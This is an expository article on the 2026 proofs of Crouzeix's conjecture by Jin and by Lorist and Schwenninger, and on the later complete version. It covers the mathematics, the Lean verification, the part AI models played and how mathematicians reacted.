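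Neither Jin's proof nor Lorist and Schwenninger's needs the bound |g| ≤ 1, the main new estimate of 2017. Jin uses the form of the correction, and Lorist and Schwenninger need only some finite bound on it. They point out that Crouzeix's 2007 paper already contained nearly all the facts their proof requires, although it did not state the identity for the correction explicitly. For their proof, at least, the main obstacle was therefore finding the right combination of known facts.

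### Old ingredients and the new step

Jin's proof also relies heavily on older work. The boundary kernel and the formula for the correction come from the earlier proofs. The fraction (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) is a standard way to turn a function bounded by 1 into one with positive real part. The positivity of K(w, z) is standard too, though Jin includes a short proof. Approximating A by matrices with distinct eigenvalues is routine.

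According to Washington University in St. Louis, Townsend and Greenbaum wrote that Jin's careful sampling strategy reduced the problem to a surprisingly simple positivity condition. Åhag and colleagues credit Jin's paper for the sampling points and the extra point at the origin, and they based their own estimates on a version with several variables.

Given the points and vectors, a reader can verify the cancellation in a few lines of linear algebra. Finding this step is much harder, because the earlier estimates give little reason to try half the conjugate eigenvalues of T, or to expect that one more sample at zero would remove n unknown functions at once.

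Jin credits Elijah Winners with a simplification in the choice of eigenvectors. The published proof uses the eigenvectors of B, whose eigenvalues are all different, even when T has repeated eigenvalues. For example, f(z) = z² takes the same value at 1/2 and −1/2, so T can have a repeated eigenvalue, and its eigenvectors then don't determine a single basis. The eigenvectors of B still make the correction diagonal. Two sampling points coincide in this case, which the positivity condition allows.

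### Why the complete version does not follow directly

In the complete version of the conjecture, the function F is matrix-valued, and F(A) is a larger matrix with blocks fᵢⱼ(A). One can still form the average and a matrix-valued function with positive real part on the disk, but the sampling step is difficult.

For an ordinary function, f(βᵢ) is a number, and half its conjugate is a point in the disk. F(βᵢ) is a matrix, so there is no single point to choose. If one sampled at each of its eigenvalues instead, each sample would generally require a different value for the same part of v, so one vector at the origin could not cancel all the corrections.

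Lorist and Schwenninger note that neither their proof nor Jin's gives the complete version directly. Theirs requires f(A) to commute with the corrections, but matrix-valued functions of A, unlike ordinary ones, need not commute with each other.

The sampling extends to a single column of functions f₁, …, f_q whose squared absolute values add up to at most 1. Their values at βᵢ form a vector of length at most 1, so Åhag and colleagues sample from a ball of q complex dimensions instead of the disk. The same bound holds for a single row.

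They also show that a counterexample for n × n matrices would need a function with at least two rows and two columns, and at most n rows and columns combined. Two rows and two columns already total four, so there are no counterexamples for n up to 3. Looi (2026) records in *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* that larger matrices needed other arguments, which OpenAI published in September.

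## How the proof was checked and what followed

Jin posted the first version of his proof on Preprints.org on 27 July 2026. Eighteen days later, Yicai Global reported that Crouzeix had checked it thoroughly. By then Townsend and Greenbaum had also worked through the argument, and Lorist and Schwenninger had posted a different proof.

### How specialists came to read it

Mathematicians often receive supposed proofs of famous conjectures from strangers, and they ignore most of them. Jin corresponded by email with two people who were unusually well prepared to read his proof. Greenbaum has studied the conjecture for years, often with Crouzeix, and Townsend had watched ChatGPT fail at it in several ways. The news reports that mention these emails do not say who wrote first or whether Jin approached anyone else.

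The proof was also short and used mostly familiar tools, so Townsend could check its key step in hours. A referee can take months to check a long proof full of new concepts.

Townsend and Greenbaum told Jin's story in "The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture" in SIAM News. Weisstein dates the article to 15 August and says they report in it that they and Crouzeix independently checked the proof. Chinese outlets published many of the same details on 13 and 14 August, so Townsend and Greenbaum had probably shared their account a little earlier.

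Jin kept revising in the meantime. He submitted the fourth version, the one later papers cite, on 6 August and posted it the next day. It is unclear which version each of the three checked.

Crouzeix and Greenbaum (2026) have since treated the constant 2 as an established fact in *Update to: Spectral sets*, dated 24 September, citing both Jin's proof and Lorist and Schwenninger's. The paper is better evidence of their judgement than a news flash, because both signed it and their new results build on the theorem.

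### What the Lean files certify

Jin's GitHub repository also contains a formal verification, as Wick notes in his article for Washington University in St. Louis. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a theorem only if it follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules.

An audit of the axioms shows whether a proof assumes a step it should prove. A Lean user can declare any statement an axiom, or mark an unfinished step with the placeholder "sorry", and the rest of the file will still run. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, no step was assumed in either of these ways.

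Neither Wick nor the Chinese report that lists the audit among Jin's files identifies who ran the audit or wrote the Lean code. Jin probably did both with an AI model's help, which is how he did the formalisation for his next paper. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check, so it matters little who ran it.

The kernel does not check whether the Lean statement means the same as the conjecture. If the definition of W(A) left out the condition that x has length 1, the set would be unbounded for any nonzero A, and so would |p| on that set for every nonconstant polynomial p. A theorem that began "if |p| is at most M on W(A)" would then be true but trivial in almost every case, because no such M would exist in those cases. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation behind Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts have to read the Lean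 code to rule out such mismatches. This is a fairly small job for the Crouzeix conjecture, since its statement needs only a matrix, a polynomial, a norm and the definition of W(A).

Other proofs have been checked by computer too. Luo's *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* comes with a separate Lean development for each proof.

### The second proof

Lorist and Schwenninger posted their proof on 4 August, eight days after Jin's first version. Schwenninger had been thinking about the problem for about ten years. He told ter Denge that he had found a simpler way to derive the constant 2.414 as a postdoctoral researcher. In July 2026 Lorist showed him results from ChatGPT that fitted those earlier ideas. They finished their ChatGPT sessions before they learned of Jin's preprint.

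Their proof starts from the same weighted average Φ as Jin's. Let |f| ≤ 1 on a smooth convex region around W(A), and let T = f(A). For every power of f, the conjugate transpose of Crouzeix and Palencia's identity is

2Φ(fⁿ)* = (T*)ⁿ + Eₙ,

where the correction Eₙ is itself a function of A. All the Eₙ therefore commute with T, and a single bound holds for all their norms. The central lemma states that these properties, together with the positivity behind Φ, force ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

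To see why, write κ for ‖T‖, assume κ > 1, and let x be a vector of length 1 that T stretches by the full factor κ. At each boundary point σ, define the error vector

u(σ) = f̄(σ)Tx − κx,

where f̄ is the complex conjugate of f. Its overall size ‖u‖² is half the integral of u(σ)*P(σ)u(σ) along the boundary, where P is the positive kernel. Let mₙ be the real part of x*EₙTⁿx. The number m₁ is the quantity m whose sign had blocked the earlier proofs.

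Expanding ‖u‖² and using the identity for n = 1 gives an upper bound:

κm₁ ≤ κ²(2 − κ) − ‖u‖².

Therefore, if κ is greater than 2, m₁ must be negative. A contradiction requires a stronger lower bound on m₁ than the earlier m₁ ≥ −1, which gives only κ ≤ 1 + √2.

Lorist and Schwenninger get a better lower bound by comparing each power with the next. With t as the length of (T*)ⁿx, the difference κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ equals κ(κ − 1)t² minus a term of size at most 2‖u‖t. Completing the square shows that, whatever t is,

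κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)).

This bounds m₁ from below in terms of m₂, m₂ in terms of m₃, and so on. Each step divides the next term by κ. Because the mₙ stay bounded, the contribution from the far end of the chain tends to zero. The losses along the way form a geometric series, which adds up to

κm₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ − 1)².

Together, the upper and lower bounds give the closing inequality:

‖u‖²(1 − 1/(κ − 1)²) ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

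If κ were 2.2, the bracket on the left would be about 0.31, so the left side could not be negative. But the right side would be about −0.97, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for every κ above 2. At κ = 2, both sides are zero, so there is no contradiction.

The improvement comes from how ‖u‖² enters both bounds. The old lower bound was −1 regardless of the size of u. The new one shrinks with u, and when κ > 2 it is too small in magnitude to offset the full ‖u‖² that the upper bound subtracts.

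According to their disclosure, the observation that u controls the comparison for every n at once emerged from the sessions with the model. They then turned it into the general lemma and wrote and verified the proof. Schwenninger told ter Denge that AI had pointed towards a path that matched their initial guesses. This understates its contribution, since the path led to the missing step.

### Regions with holes

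The lemma also holds when the kernel's total is ρI instead of 2I, for any positive ρ. The bound is then the larger of ρ and 1 + √(ρ/2). Crouzeix and Greenbaum rewrote the argument in this form and used it to improve every bound in a paper they published in 2019.

One of their regions is a convex set around W(A) with a round hole centred at ξ. The hole's radius can be up to 1/w, where w is the largest absolute value in the numerical range of (A − ξI)⁻¹. The constant for this region falls from 3 + 2√3, about 6.46, to 4. If the removed disk instead cuts into the edge of the convex set, with a quarter of its circle inside the set, the constant is 2.5.

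This could help with GMRES, an equation solver for which the bound over W(A) is useless when W(A) contains zero. If zero is close enough to the edge of W(A), removing a disk that is centered at zero and crosses the edge leaves a region that neither contains nor surrounds zero. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero can then be small throughout that region. Removing a disk entirely inside W(A) would not help, because by the maximum principle the polynomial would still have absolute value at least 1 somewhere on the edge of the hole.

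### When the constant is exactly 2

On 1 September, five weeks after the first preprint, Jin posted *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* (2026). The earlier theorem did not determine which matrices need the constant 2. Jin proves that if 2 is the best constant for a matrix A, then W(A) is a disk. This explains why Greenbaum and Overton's computer searches had repeatedly found disks when the ratio reached 2.

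Jin built this proof on Lorist and Schwenninger's argument. When κ = 2, all their inequalities must be equalities, so ‖u‖ = 0. Then P(σ)u(σ) = 0 at almost every boundary point, which closely relates the boundary values of f to the matrix. Jin deduces that f is a quotient of two polynomials and that |f| = 1 exactly on the boundary of W(A). A classical determinant also describes the tangent lines of that boundary, and only a circle satisfies both descriptions.

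The matrix [0 2; 0 0] with f(z) = z illustrates the first step. Here x = (0, 1) and Tx = (2, 0), so u(σ) = (2σ̄, −2), which is nonzero. On the unit circle the kernel is a multiple of [1 σ̄; σ 1], and multiplying it by u(σ) gives zero for every σ.

The numerical range must be a disk for the ratio to reach 2, but not every matrix whose range is a disk reaches it. For example, the 3×3 matrix with entries 1 and 2 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a disk of radius √5/2, about 1.12, as its numerical range. Åhag and colleagues showed that when the disk is centred at zero, only a multiple of a power of z can reach the ratio 2. For this matrix, z gives 1.79, z² gives 1.6 and higher powers give zero, so no polynomial reaches 2. If both entries are 1 instead, z² gives exactly 2.

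No smaller constant works for all matrices whose numerical range lies in some other fixed shape, either. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin considers an ellipse with half-axes 1 + δ and 1 − δ, with 0 < δ < 1. He constructs 2n×2n matrices whose numerical range lies inside the ellipse and whose ratio is at least 2/(1 + δⁿ). For half-axes of 1.5 and 0.5, a 10×10 matrix gives 1.94 and a 20×20 matrix gives 1.998.

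Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to develop the proof, write the Lean version and edit the language. He writes that he reviewed all the output, and he published the record of the conversation. The algebraic geometry in this paper is far from anything in his February preprint, but because he had so much help from the model, the paper is weak evidence of what he has learned since.

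The rigidity paper is his latest known work, and he has said little in public outside his papers.

### The complete version

The complete version of the conjecture, for functions whose values are matrices, did not follow from either of the first two proofs. It matters because a theorem Vern Paulsen published in 1984 turns it into a statement about coordinates. If it holds, every matrix A has a change of coordinates S, with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ at most 2, after which the inequality holds on W(A) with the constant 1. For A = [0 2; 0 0], S can be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. It turns A into [0 1; 0 0], which has norm 1, so von Neumann's inequality applies on the unit disk, which is W(A).

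Progress began with small matrices. Looi finished a proof for sizes up to 3×3 in early August and sent it to several colleagues. Åhag and colleagues had posted their own proof by 1 September, when Jin cited it. On 31 October Looi published a much shorter argument that shows why matrix size matters.

Suppose a matrix-valued function F, with values of norm at most 1, makes ‖F(A)‖ as large as possible, and that ‖F(A)‖ exceeds 2. F(A) stretches some input vector by a factor of ‖F(A)‖. The input and output vectors each split into blocks with as many entries as A has rows. Looi varies F slightly and finds that every block of the input must be perpendicular to every block of the output.

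Three-dimensional space has only three mutually perpendicular directions, so the blocks on one side must all lie on a single line. If they are the input blocks, a single column of functions produces the same norm, and the bound 2 holds for columns. If they are the output blocks, transposing all the matrices swaps the two sides, so the same argument applies. For 4×4 matrices, the argument no longer works because the blocks on each side can span a plane.

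There was some reason to doubt the general case. Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford had also conjectured a complete form of their abstract problem, and Åhag and colleagues disproved it with an example whose constant lies between 2.002 and 2.268. The example did not disprove Crouzeix's complete conjecture, because its matrices do not all commute, whereas ordinary functions of a single matrix always do. But it showed that a proof would need more than the abstract assumptions.

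OpenAI proved the complete version for matrices of every size in two preprints, dated 23 and 26 September. Looi cites both and presents the October paper only as a short proof for small matrices. Both forms of Crouzeix's conjecture have now been proved with the constant 2, so the remark by Åhag and colleagues that 1 + √2 is still the best general bound for the complete version is out of date.

### Was the problem ripe?

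Wick suggests that the conjecture was "ripe", meaning that the necessary mathematics already existed but nobody had found the right combination. He distinguishes problems that need a new theory from problems that need a wider search through existing ideas. A human researcher may seriously try a handful of approaches over several years, while an AI system can try many more and discard the failures with little effort. Wick counts the second proof as evidence that the Crouzeix conjecture needed a wider search rather than a new theory.

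The two proofs support him. One samples a function at carefully chosen points and the other compares successive powers, but both start from the same old kernel. Two such different short proofs would be hard to explain if the problem had required a new theory.

The two proofs appeared within eight days of each other largely because both teams used the same newly released model. The short gap is limited evidence of how often a search like Jin's works. Estimating that would require knowing how many other open problems people gave the model that month without success.

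It is also easier to recognize that a problem was ripe after it has been solved. Nearly all the facts behind the second proof had been in print since Crouzeix's 2007 paper, but specialists who knew them well had not found how to combine them. Townsend's failed attempts with earlier versions of ChatGPT suggest that the problem became "ripe" only when a good enough searcher appeared. Wick's proposal to run small trial searches on several problems before committing much computing power would test the idea more fairly, because the predictions would come before the results.

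Schwenninger, who had worked on the problem for a decade, underestimated what the new methods could do. He told ter Denge that AI would not yet be able to solve the remaining variant, the complete version, but OpenAI's first preprint on it is dated less than two months after his own proof.

### Reactions

In a passage quoted by the link blog Kottke, Townsend and Greenbaum write that only a few years ago it was hard to imagine AI contributing the decisive idea in such a proof. "Now it has happened in our field", they write. Greenbaum has since used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro in many parts of her September paper with Crouzeix.

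Other mathematicians were uneasy. Schwenninger was due to give a keynote that summer at IWOTA, an operator theory conference in Canada, on the many attempts to prove the conjecture. He rewrote the talk to present the solution. He found the atmosphere at the conference strange, because people feared that AI would soon make them redundant. He does not expect that to happen quickly, but he feels that an era of quiet thinking about such problems is ending. The post on Quantum Calculus calls AI a cancer, though it concedes that people can still understand and verify the proof.

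In China, the coverage centred on Jin's profession and on Crouzeix's confirmation. Yicai Global fitted both into a two-sentence news flash.

Townsend and Greenbaum ended their article by asking whether mathematicians could absorb such results if they began to arrive in large numbers. Wick expects refereeing to become the bottleneck and junior researchers to wait longest for someone to evaluate their work.

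On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with 377 proofs, and withdrew three of the papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine. The two preprints on the complete Crouzeix conjecture may be part of this release, since at least one other paper in it has the same date, 23 September. About 42% of the papers came with a Lean verification, but some readers complained that the writing was too vague or jumbled to follow. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has more than 800 members, called for a boycott of OpenAI.

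Jin's proof had been much easier to understand because it was one short argument about a problem its readers already knew well, and because Jin answered their emails.
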